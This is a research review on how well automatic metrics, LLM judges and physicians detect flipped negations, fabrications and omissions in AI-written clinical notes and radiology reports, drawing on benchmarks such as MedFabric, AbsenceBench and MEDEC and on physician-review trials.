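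The synonyms are the weak part of this test because some of them change the meaning. Palau and colleagues treat "disc bulge" and "disc protrusion" as equivalent, but in standard spinal terminology a protrusion is a type of herniation and a bulge is not. They also count swapping "stenosis" and "narrowing" as a serious error, although the words mean nearly the same thing. Headers and repeated sentences make a fairer comparison, since neither changes what the report says about the patient.

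*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used a language model to introduce negations into whole summaries, and an automatic check found more contradictions in these than in other rewrites. Someone would have had to compare each negation with a long source document to learn which ones had made a summary false. Without that comparison, a metric's lower score for a negated summary could be either correct or too low.

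Some planted errors should escape word-overlap metrics by design. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) lists several for clinical notes and gives the reason for each. Moving a sentence from the assessment to the patient's history changes no words. Inserting an invented normal finding, such as "cranial nerves II–XII intact", may even raise a score that counts shared medical concepts. Scribes made the same kind of error when they documented physical examinations for telephone calls.

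### MedFabric

*MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of small edits, but the errors were planted in medical answers, not summaries. GPT-4o rewrote answers to medical research questions and then made a false copy of each with a minimal edit to a term, number, comparison or negation. One edit changed a study's finding of increased mortality in people "with" head injuries to people "without" them. The true and false versions in the 646 pairs were nearly identical, with a median ROUGE-L of 0.95.

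The detectors had to label each answer as true or fabricated. The score, macro F1, averages performance on the two labels. Random guessing gets about 50 percent, and giving every answer the same label gets 33.3 percent.

| Detector | Evidence | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong language model | Correct passage | 91% |
| GPT-4o | None | 60.2% |
| Entailment model | Correct passage | 56.6% |
| Three human annotators, majority vote | Retrieved excerpt | 53.3% |
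| Embedding models | None | 41–48% |

When detectors were given an unrelated passage, detection fell to as low as 35 percent, worse than with no passage. Access to the right evidence mattered more than the type of detector, except for the entailment model, which stayed close to chance even with the correct passage.

Negation flips were the hardest edits to catch. A detector with access to evidence caught 58.8 percent of them, compared with about 65 percent of swapped terms, 76.5 percent of changed numbers and 82.4 percent of reversed comparisons. Kwok and colleagues explain that a detector can check whether a number appears in the passage. After a negation flip, every important word still matches. Negation flips make up only 11 percent of the benchmark, or about 70 pairs, so the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points and the gap between negation flips and swapped terms could be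 due to chance.

The benchmark is also harder than an ordinary set of errors because Kwok and colleagues kept only false answers that a language model had wrongly preferred to the true ones. Annotators checked a sample of 120 pairs and found that 14 percent of the supposed fabrications were not factual errors, so even a perfect detector would be marked wrong on some pairs.

The human result of 53.3 percent also calls for caution because it doesn't predict how well a doctor would do with the full record. The paper's abstract describes the annotators as expert clinicians, but the methods section mentions only biomedical training, and the limitations section recommends licensed clinicians for future work. The annotators also saw only a short excerpt, which might not have contained the fact they needed.

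A summary's source is always available in principle. The 91 percent figure is probably more relevant when that source is one short report. With a hospital record of dozens of notes, the checker first has to find the right passage, and picking the wrong one could be worse than having none.

### Present, absent or unmentioned

Researchers building AI to write radiology reports have gone further in designing metrics around findings. Like a clinical summary, a radiology report can say that a finding is present, say that it is absent, or omit it. But these AI tools work from images rather than text, so this research does not test summarization.

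*RadSight* uses two such metrics. Clinical efficacy F1 turns each report into a list of findings, marks each finding as present or not, and compares the list with the correct labels. RaTEScore extracts medical terms from the generated and reference reports and compares their embeddings, with a penalty if only one report negates a term. Both metrics should handle "no evidence of" better than ROUGE does.

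In *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that neither metric handles it well enough. Clinical efficacy F1 has only two labels, so it treats "no nodule" the same as not mentioning one. A report that falsely rules out a nodule scores no lower than one that fails to mention it. For the same reason, the metric doesn't penalize a report for leaving out a pertinent negative.

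Li and colleagues tested RaTEScore and GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to count matching findings and errors, on 7,820 chest CT reports from five AI systems. They estimated how each type of statement affected the score, compared with leaving the finding unmentioned, while adjusting for differences between scans and between systems. On a scale of 0 to 100, GREEN was 2.5 points higher for each finding correctly ruled out and 1.3 points lower for each finding falsely reported. But it was also 1.0 point higher for each denial of a finding that was present, the same gain as for correctly reporting the finding. RaTEScore was 0.6 points higher for each such denial. A system that hadn't detected a nodule would therefore score better by ruling it out than by not mentioning it.

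RaTEScore's result is surprising because the metric has a penalty for negation. One possible reason is that "no nodule" still partly matches "nodule" after the penalty, while a report that omits the nodule has nothing to match. These results are statistical associations in real output rather than tests with planted errors, so some other feature of the reports could contribute. The paper also promotes the team's own system, which made the fewest false denials.

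One system can also score higher overall than another while making more false denials, which are statements that wrongly rule out a finding. Reg2RG made 64.2 false denials per 100 reports, about twice as many as DiffVP's 32.9. A hospital choosing by GREEN score would still pick Reg2RG, which scored 37.6 against DiffVP's 34.4. Their RaTEScores were almost the same (66.9 for Reg2RG and 67.3 for DiffVP).

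GREEN penalizes reports that contain far too many negative statements. When Li and colleagues made their system rule out nearly everything it had not detected, it wrote about 53 negative statements per report, and its GREEN score dropped from 49.6 to 17.3. A report with a normal number of negative statements, a few of them false, is more worrying.

Li and colleagues propose reporting three figures instead of one: F1 for positive findings, F1 for negative findings, and the number of false denials per 100 reports. This would suit clinical summaries too, because it separates reversed findings from omitted ones and gives credit for pertinent negatives. The figures still depend on the reference, however. Li and colleagues cite chest X-ray research in which shortening the normal statements in the reference reports changed the models' ranking.

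The metric in *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the two reports it compares into single findings and never matches two statements that can't both be true, however similar their wording. "No nodule" therefore gets no partial credit for resembling "nodule".

### Agreement with clinicians

A metric that fails on planted errors could still be useful if it usually ranks real summaries as clinicians do. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) compared metrics with clinicians' judgments of 29 AI-written summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV. Six clinicians checked the conditions, medicines and actions in the summaries against the patients' notes and found errors in 18 percent of these items. The researchers calculated how closely each metric's scores followed the error rates of the summaries'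 245 sentences.

The best existing metric was BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source. Its correlation with the clinicians' error rates was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, so it accounted for about 29 percent of the variation between sentences. BERTScore reached 0.48. Entailment reached 0.45, slightly below the 0.46 for the share of words copied from the notes.

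Measuring copying worked well because the summaries came from an older model that copied 95 percent of its words. Among the quarter of sentences with the least copying, BARTScore's correlation fell to 0.30, while versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. Current models paraphrase more, so these lower figures probably better indicate how the metrics would perform today. Copied text can also be wrong. One summary repeated "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge.

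Entailment did best on incorrect details, the category that would include flipped negations, such as "afebrile" for a patient with a fever. All the metrics did poorly on missing details, a category that covered only gaps in something the summary mentioned, such as saying that a patient "ambulated independently" when the patient needed a walker. The clinicians labeled items in the summary, so they couldn't label an allergy that the summary never mentioned. The study therefore doesn't test whether the metrics catch complete omissions.

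The metrics agreed best with clinicians when they compared each summary sentence with only one or two closely matching source sentences. With the full set of notes, the results varied widely, and the lowest correlation was −0.17. But Adams and colleagues point out that narrowing the source can hide errors. If the summary gives an outdated laboratory result, the closest match is the outdated entry, so the sentence looks correct.

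Newer work on stories also suggests that these metrics are less reliable on long sources. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human ratings of factual accuracy. For stories of about 800 tokens, the correlations were weak but positive (0.25 for ROUGE-1, 0.19 for BERTScore and 0.09 for BARTScore). For books of about 127,000 tokens, all three were negative (−0.20, −0.13 and −0.30), so more accurate summaries tended to score slightly lower. Stories differ from medical records, but a long hospital stay can also produce far more text than these metrics were designed for.

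*RadRef* (2026) describes a radiology metric that needs no reference report and scores omissions separately. Two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports, half written by AI and half by radiologists. The metric ranked the AI report and the radiologist's report for the same X-ray in the same order as the two readers did in 63 percent of cases, or 68.5 percent with other settings, compared with about 50 percent by chance. For omissions, its correlation with the readers was 0.295, not far below the 0.386 between the two readers. Because the readers agreed so little about what was missing, even a much better metric would be hard to recognize.

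## Planted-error tests of language models used as judges

An LLM judge is more flexible than these metrics. It is a language model that reads the source and the summary, then reports errors or gives a score. Its prompt contains both texts, a criterion (for example, whether the transcript supports everything in the note) and the answer format. Fox and colleagues paid about half a cent per call, so a vendor could afford to check every note its scribe writes.

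Few researchers have studied these judges on clinical summaries. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which seven concern clinical documentation or summarization. The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from an August 2026 study of model judges by Fox and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Composo. They recommend a detector they designed themselves. But they also tested the judge from Composo's own product, which did badly on omissions, and they released the benchmark and their prompts.

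### Detection, false alarms and paired discrimination

To test a judge, researchers plant one error in a note and keep the intact version for comparison. The detection rate is the share of flawed notes that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact notes that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge that flags every note has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. If the judge gives scores, researchers must also decide which scores count as flags, such as 7 or less out of 10.

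Paired discrimination measures whether the judge can tell a flawed note from its twin:

Paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × ties) / all pairs

One of Fox and colleagues' judges scored the note with the missing fact lower in 27 percent of omission pairs, gave both notes the same score in 63 percent, and scored the note with the missing fact higher in the other 10 percent. Counting each tie as half, its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585. A coin flip would get 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect judge would get 1.

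For a judge that answers only yes or no, the three measures are linked:

Paired discrimination ≈ ½ + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

If such a judge flags 40 percent of flawed notes and 32 percent of intact ones, its paired discrimination is only about 0.54. Paired discrimination can show whether a judge responds to an error, but it overstates how useful the judge would be in a clinic, where nobody has an intact version of the note to compare. A related measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen intact note scores better than a randomly chosen flawed one, again with half credit for ties.

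### How to remove a fact from a note

Fox and colleagues needed notes that were known for certain to lack a particular fact. They first had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. They tested this step on consultations they had written themselves, and the model found 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. They then used the model's lists to repair the clinicians' reference notes, which became the intact version in each pair.

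Next, a model marked every place where the intact note stated a given fact. A model from another company checked the marks and corrected them for 23 percent of facts. Software then deleted either every statement of the fact or only the main one. Where a deletion left broken grammar or a clause that depended on the missing text, a model fixed the wording.

Two models from different companies checked that the fact (or its main statement) was gone, that every other fact was still there and that the note read naturally. A further model call settled disagreements. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal of a fact passed. The most common problems were a surviving trace of the fact (29 attempts) and a note that was visibly cut (28). In an earlier round, one note had a finding deleted, but its impression still included a statement that the findings pointed to a chest-wall origin.

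The final evaluation set has 293 omission pairs. In 150 of them, no trace of the omitted fact remains in the note. In 86 a fragment survives, and in 57 the note still states the fact in full somewhere else. Another 202 pairs contain commission errors, 95 of them additions and 107 alterations. The set also has 112 intact notes, one for each consultation. None of the patients are real.

All the commission pairs come from an earlier version of the benchmark, while most of the omission pairs are new. This difference could have distorted the comparison. But when Fox and colleagues used only the new omission pairs, the best judge's gap between the two kinds of error grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329.

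### Eight judges and the same gap

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three choices: whether the judge checked faithfulness alone or completeness too, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. All eight used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and answers capped at 1,024 tokens, to match the cost and speed of routine checking.

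| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
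| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for commission errors and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The simplest judge flagged 84 percent of notes with a commission error but 9.6 percent of notes with an omission, about the same as its false-alarm rate. Its prompt covered only faithfulness, and a note can be faithful but incomplete, so its failures on omissions are less telling than those of the four judges whose prompts also covered missing information.

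Two of those four flagged over 40 percent of notes with omissions, but also nearly a third of intact notes. Suppose 15 percent of a clinic's notes contain an omission, roughly the share in the scribe census. The yes/no judge asked eight times would flag about 336 of 1,000 notes, and only 63 of those, or 19 percent, would contain an omission. That is hardly better than the 15 percent expected from picking notes at random.

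The judges that gave scores raised fewer false alarms but found almost no errors. The best detected 8.3 percent of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 6.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the score cut-off would not have helped much, because AUC for omissions was between 0.503 and 0.575 for all eight judges, where 0.5 is chance level.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, though, because a sensible judge might ignore a trivial omission. Only 151 of the 293 omissions are critical under the study's rubric, compared with at least 189 of the 202 commission errors. For critical omissions alone, the best omission judge reached 0.683, against 0.939 for commissions, so the gap shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.26 but is still large.

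Other judge designs also scored lower on omissions than on commissions. Composo's production judge scored 0.886 on commissions and 0.518 on omissions. G-Eval, a published method that scores several qualities separately, scored 0.890 and 0.568. The team's handwritten prompt, which included eight worked examples about omissions, reached only 0.639 on omissions and did worse than most of the others on commissions (0.754). The one exception was a design that checks a list of facts one by one, an approach that Fox and colleagues developed into a working detector.

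### Five kinds of remedy

Comparing the eight judges also tests three remedies. On average, asking about completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052, asking for a score raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. Together, the three raised it from 0.500 to 0.634. None produced a judge that could find omissions in single notes without also flagging many intact notes.

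Changing the wording of the judge's prompt was a fourth remedy. Composo's production prompt included the instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting it lowered the detection rate for omissions from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the detection rate to 25.6 percent. The false-alarm rate was 12.1 percent with all three wordings.

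The judge flagged 26 percent of the notes with omissions and 12 percent of the intact ones, so it is probably picking up a real but weak signal, though it misses about three quarters of the omissions. Fox and colleagues don't count it as usable because they require a false-alarm rate of 10 percent or less, which is a reasonable but arbitrary limit.

The last remedy was GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on examples, has a second model rewrite the prompt based on the mistakes, and keeps rewrites that score better. In the main experiment on a whole-note judge, the winning prompt gained 7.3 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but only 0.4 points on 47 new ones. Three runs of the original prompt on those 47 had ranged from 0.531 to 0.649, so the 0.4-point gain is far too small to distinguish from noise.

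The first of the team's three GEPA searches produced a prompt with a false-alarm rate of 9.1 percent on the notes used to develop it and 21.9 percent on the evaluation set. Anyone who tunes a judge on a few dozen notes could similarly underestimate its false-alarm rate.

### More reasoning and a different model

GPT-5.4 had no room to reason before it answered in any of the tests of these remedies. This matters most for GEPA, because the winning prompt from its first search required the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for each in the note, which is hard to do without room to reason.

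Fox and colleagues later reran some prompts with a high reasoning setting and a limit of 12,000 tokens. On the 47 held-out consultations, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 for a plain prompt that asked for a score. GEPA's first winning prompt rose from 0.546 to 0.669 and became the second of the study's two working detectors. The hand-written prompt hardly changed, from 0.635 to 0.649. Scores on commissions also rose, so a gap remained between omissions and commissions. The team didn't repeat the GEPA search with reasoning turned on, which might have found a better prompt.

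Changing the model made more difference on single notes. Fox and colleagues gave two of the eight prompts, unchanged, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the prompt that asked for one score covering faithfulness and completeness, Gemini reached 0.961 on commissions and 0.683 on omissions, compared with 0.895 and 0.585 for GPT-5.4. Over three runs, Gemini detected 19.1 to 20.5 percent of omissions, with false-alarm rates of 0.9 to 3.6 percent.

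That is usable detection from an ordinary prompt by the study's own definition. With a looser rule that flagged any score below 10, Gemini detected 44.9 percent of omissions at a 9.6 percent false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues warn that this cut-off works only because Gemini gave nearly all the intact notes a perfect score, which may not happen elsewhere. Even so, their finding that no design works on single notes applies only to GPT-5.4 without reasoning, as they say themselves. Gemini's better detection may come partly from its reasoning, which can't be turned off and ran at its minimum setting.

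Fox and colleagues ran the GPT-5.4 judge with the best omission score on 261 real notes from their scribe census. It flagged 29.9 percent of the 87 notes with a verified omission and 9.8 percent of the 174 notes in which the census had found nothing. This looks better than the benchmark result, but the judge may have flagged many of the 87 notes for a wrong statement rather than the missing fact. Unlike test notes with one planted error, those 87 notes contained 284 verified findings of all kinds, an average of more than three each.

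### When the note states the fact somewhere else

Judges did worst when the note repeated the deleted fact elsewhere. For the GPT-5.4 judge with the best omission score, paired discrimination was 0.690 when no trace of the fact remained, 0.607 when a fragment remained and 0.526 when the note still stated it in full. Gemini's figures were 0.771, 0.643 and 0.509. More reasoning didn't help when the fact was still stated in full.

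Whether a judge should flag such a note is debatable. Fox and colleagues found the surviving statement under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases, but in 37 of the 61 it was in the assessment and plan, which the next doctor is likely to read.

Leaving out these disputed pairs would raise the best omission score for a GPT-5.4 judge only slightly, from 0.634 to about 0.66.

### Why a missing fact is hard to find

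Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to omissions leaving no text to check. A judge that starts from the note has nothing to prompt it to look for a missing allergy.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gap outside medicine. It gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about 10 percent of its lines or numbers removed, and asked for the exact missing items. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Unlike a model judging clinical summaries, these models didn't have to recognize paraphrases or decide what was important.

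The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2 percent. It scored 95.4 percent on number sequences but only 30.9 percent on code. Fu and colleagues also inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code and asked three of the models to find them. The three scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on code. On the omission task, their scores were 56.9 percent lower on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for using them to check clinical notes that lack a single important fact.

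Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of a text to one another. For each word, the model computes a query and compares it with keys computed from other words, and the best matches have the most influence. Deleted text has no key in the shortened copy for a query to match. When the researchers inserted a marker at each deletion, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average.

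The marker experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because showing where to look would help almost any reader, whatever the mechanism. The original document still contains the missing line, so a model could find it by checking the original line by line. Fu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models try something like this, because the models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained. Among models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning improved scores by only 7.9 percent. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

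Whether attention is the cause matters less for a model judging clinical summaries. Someone would have to know where a fact was missing before inserting a marker there, so markers can't help. Giving the model a list of facts to look for can help, and both of Fox and colleagues' working detectors use one.

### Evidence from other tests

Fox and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they also tested a judge on errors that doctors had labeled. *MEDEC* (2024) is a benchmark of medical texts that are either correct or contain one error. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, MEDEC has 3,848 texts and five kinds of error: diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy and the organism causing an infection. All five involve wrong content, so MEDEC can test judges on errors of commission but not omission.

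On 300 MEDEC texts, the GPT-5.4 judge with the best omission score had a paired discrimination of 0.827 and detected 51.3 percent of the errors at a 10 percent false-alarm rate. Its AUC was 0.811, compared with 0.575 on the omission pairs. MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge had to use medical knowledge to recognize that a statement was wrong. This differs from checking faithfulness and is probably harder when the false statement is plausible.

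Results on MEDEC also show that a higher detection rate can be misleading. Fox and colleagues compared two prompts that were identical except that one also asked whether the text was complete. None of the texts had an omission to find, but the extra question made the judge flag more texts, both with and without errors. Detection rose from 87.8 to 96.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 52.8 to 72.9 percent.

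*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on completeness. Three models judged whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important, using different scoring instructions and, in some tests, worked examples. AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, excluding one test whose design inflated the scores. The judges would have saved clinicians almost no work, because catching 90 percent of the incomplete answers would still have meant reviewing at least 90 percent of all the answers.

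Agreement on the verdict could also be misleading. When judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6 percent of cases. In one example, the clinician called the answer incomplete because it didn't warn about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen. The judge's stated reason was a lack of advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

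DeLucia and colleagues found mixed results when they gave judges worked examples, though they conclude that the examples only made judges flag more answers, without helping them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. With one set of instructions, worked examples raised the AUC of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 0.53 to 0.63 on one dataset but lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58. The verdicts attributed to clinicians on that dataset came from GPT-4.1, which applied criteria that clinicians had written.

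Judging a chatbot's answer also differs from judging a summary because there is no transcript, so the judge has to work out what a good answer should have contained. DeLucia and colleagues didn't plant commission errors for comparison, so their study shows that judges are poor at assessing completeness, but not that they are worse at it than at finding false statements.

Fox and colleagues describe two other studies that compare the two kinds of error. Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer lists and found that the models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) tested a clinical judge in three languages, and its scores changed about half as much when they deleted content as when they modified it.

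By contrast, one study of a mental health chatbot's responses (Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found that judges had higher F1 scores for omissions than for hallucinations. Fox and colleagues attribute this to differences in the task and the metric. F1 depends on how common an error is. A judge that detects 50 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of error-free texts gets an F1 of 0.63 if half the texts contain the error, but only 0.29 if one in 20 does. If omissions were much more common than hallucinations, a judge could have a higher F1 for omissions even if it was worse at detecting them. This is plausible, but Fox and colleagues give no figures from the study to show that it accounts for the whole difference.

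### Where a flipped negation falls

A flipped negation is an alteration, so judges should detect it much more often than an omission. The note contains a false statement that the transcript contradicts. Composo's production prompt also lists denials changed to positive reports among the errors to flag.

Fox and colleagues don't report a separate result for negations. They group flipped negations with errors such as wrong doses and the wrong side of the body in a set of 107 alterations, and their main results combine these with 95 additions. A high average could therefore hide poor performance on negations. If 20 of the 202 commission pairs were flipped negations, a judge could order only eight of those 20 correctly and still score 0.94 by getting every other pair right. In Kwok and colleagues' test of small edits to medical answers, negation flips had the lowest detection rate of any edit,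 though the difference could have been due to chance.

The benchmark's pairs are public, and each records what was changed, so someone could score the negations separately. There may be too few of them to estimate a rate precisely.

When a note leaves out a negative finding altogether, the judge has to detect an omission. The study's rubric classes the omission as critical when the missing finding justified the treatment, for example when a doctor treated chest pain as a muscle problem because the patient had no cardiac symptoms.

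The sweeping negatives in the Tortus audit fall between flipped negations and omissions. "No other significant symptoms" gives the judge a sentence to check, but no particular symptom to look up. To find the error, the judge has to search the transcript for every symptom the patient reported, much as it would for an omission.

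## Experiments on physicians reviewing AI drafts

Model judges miss most omissions, so the clinician who reads and signs a draft is often the last person who could notice a missing fact. Some regulators, including Britain's, rely on that review. Approval rates are a poor guide to how well clinicians catch errors. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reported 92 percent approval, but that figure doesn't show what the doctors overlooked. To measure that, researchers need to give doctors drafts with known errors and check which ones remain after review.

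### Four errors in 18 messages

Biro and colleagues, who audited two scribes, also tested how physicians review AI drafts, but used replies to patients instead of summaries. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

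For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately, epocrates reports. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since 65 to 75 percent left each error in, another 20 to 40 percent must have edited the draft but missed the error. A hospital that uses edit counts as evidence that doctors check drafts would count these physicians as careful reviewers.

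In the survey afterwards, 95 percent of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90 percent trusted them, 75 percent thought them safe to use and 70 percent thought them accurate.

Checking a drafted reply to a patient differs from checking a summary. The patient's message is short and easy to compare with the draft, but the draft gives advice, so finding an error can require a diagnosis, such as recognizing ketoacidosis from the child's symptoms. A reviewer can catch a penicillin allergy missing from a note just by comparing the note with what the patient said. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one.

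The sample is small too. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share could be from about 43 to 82 percent. Even 43 percent is too high to treat a physician's signature as proof that a draft is correct.

### Doctors removed additions but left wrong expansions

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomized 153 children going home from a pediatric emergency department. Doctors assembled one group's discharge documents from standard templates. For the other group, they edited drafts written by an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers. The researchers analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

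The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements (82 percent) that the model had added without support, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27 percent) that it had written out wrongly. ("MS", for instance, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.) The difference between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few errors.

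An invented statement probably stands out because it describes something the doctor doesn't remember. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation appears where the right one should be, and a doctor who knows what the abbreviation meant may read the right meaning into it. A flipped negation is more like a wrong expansion than an invented statement, because the topic is right and the sentence belongs in the note. If that similarity is what matters, doctors will miss most flipped negations too, but the trial didn't test this.

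In a Korean experiment, most doctors also removed a fabricated treatment from an AI draft. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians in Seoul to write discharge notes for the same 50 past cases twice, first from scratch and then, an hour later, by editing drafts from a small language model the team had fine-tuned on the hospital's own cases. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the least experienced left it in. With only one fabrication and six physicians, the study is too small to show much about the effect of experience.

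### Zero in 117

In the pediatric trial, no final record for physicians contained a discrepancy that the reviewers rated as seriously consequential, but 117 records are too few to rule out a worrying rate of such discrepancies.

If a share p of all records had a serious discrepancy, the chance of finding none in 117 would be (1 − p)^117. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

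p = 1 − 0.05^(1/117) ≈ 0.025

So if one record in 40 had a serious discrepancy, a trial of this size would still find none about one time in 20.

Even that limit is too low for AI drafts, because 59 of the 117 records came from templates. The same calculation for the 58 that began as AI drafts gives a limit of 5.0 percent. A department that sends home 100 children a day could have up to five seriously wrong records a day and still be consistent with the trial.

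Despite the clean result, the doctors left at least 20 known errors (four additions and 16 wrong expansions) in 58 records, or about one for every three records. The reviewers evidently thought none of these would do serious harm. But the harm from a wrong expansion depends a lot on the abbreviation, so another 20 errors might include some that would.

### What editing did to completeness

Song and colleagues also found six omissions in the 50 drafts. To judge how much they mattered, they looked for the same items in notes the physicians wrote from scratch. Of the 36 notes they checked (six physicians for each of six cases), 21 also lacked the item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items had low salience and were not critical to safety.

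That is only partly convincing. In the other 15 notes, a physician working alone had thought the item worth writing down. Doctors in a hurry also leave out important things, and physicians in this study took a median of 69.5 seconds to type a note without AI.

A bigger problem is that the researchers checked the edited notes for the invented splint but not for the six missing items, so the study shows how often physicians deleted an invention but not how often they restored a missing fact. The 21 notes suggest that the restoration rate would be low, because a physician who leaves an item out of their own note probably won't notice that it is missing from a draft. If physicians restored only the items they would have written themselves, they would restore at most 15 of 36, or 42 percent. Because the model and the doctor tend to leave out the same things, the doctor is a weaker safeguard against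 omissions than a reader with different habits would be.

Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each had come about.

| Score out of 5 | Written without AI | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

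Physicians' edits made the AI drafts slightly less complete and correct, though the edited notes were still better than those written without AI. The physicians seem to have spent most of their editing time trimming. They kept much of the model's wording, and for five of the six, the edited notes were closer to the draft than to what they had written themselves an hour before.

The drop in completeness is small and may not be real. The raters saw each AI draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognize it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing, the drafts and the edited notes no longer differed significantly in completeness or correctness, though this analysis used far fewer ratings and so was less able to detect a difference. The raters also agreed poorly on correctness, with a coefficient of 0.39. The study shows fairly clearly that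 editing made the notes more concise, with no sign that it made them more complete.

### Do people miss omissions more than other errors?

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of speech recognition and AI in clinical documentation. They write that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because this requires "recognising what is absent rather than correcting what is present". The studies they cite for this include the Tortus audit, which counted omissions in notes but didn't test whether a doctor about to sign would notice them. Biro and colleagues made a similar point in their scribe audit, and omissions are in fact harder for model judges to detect.

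Fox and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the message experiment, suggesting that difficulty with omissions is characteristic of machine judges, not of reviewing in general. The physicians in the experiment caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors.

The message experiment is too small to support that. The two overlooked emergencies presumably count as the omissions, and the typo and the outdated vaccine advice as the objective errors. With 20 physicians, this gives 40 judgments of each kind. With so few judgments, the observed rates could easily be similar even if the true rates differed by 20 percentage points in either direction.

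The errors also differ in seriousness. A missed emergency is much more serious than a typo, so physicians may have paid it more attention than they would a less dramatic omission. The ketoacidosis case is also not a pure omission. The draft contained advice about stomach viruses, so physicians had a wrong sentence to object to, and still only five of the 20 flagged it. A note that is correct except for a missing allergy has no such sentence. My guess is that O'Kane and colleagues are right about summaries, but nobody has shown it.

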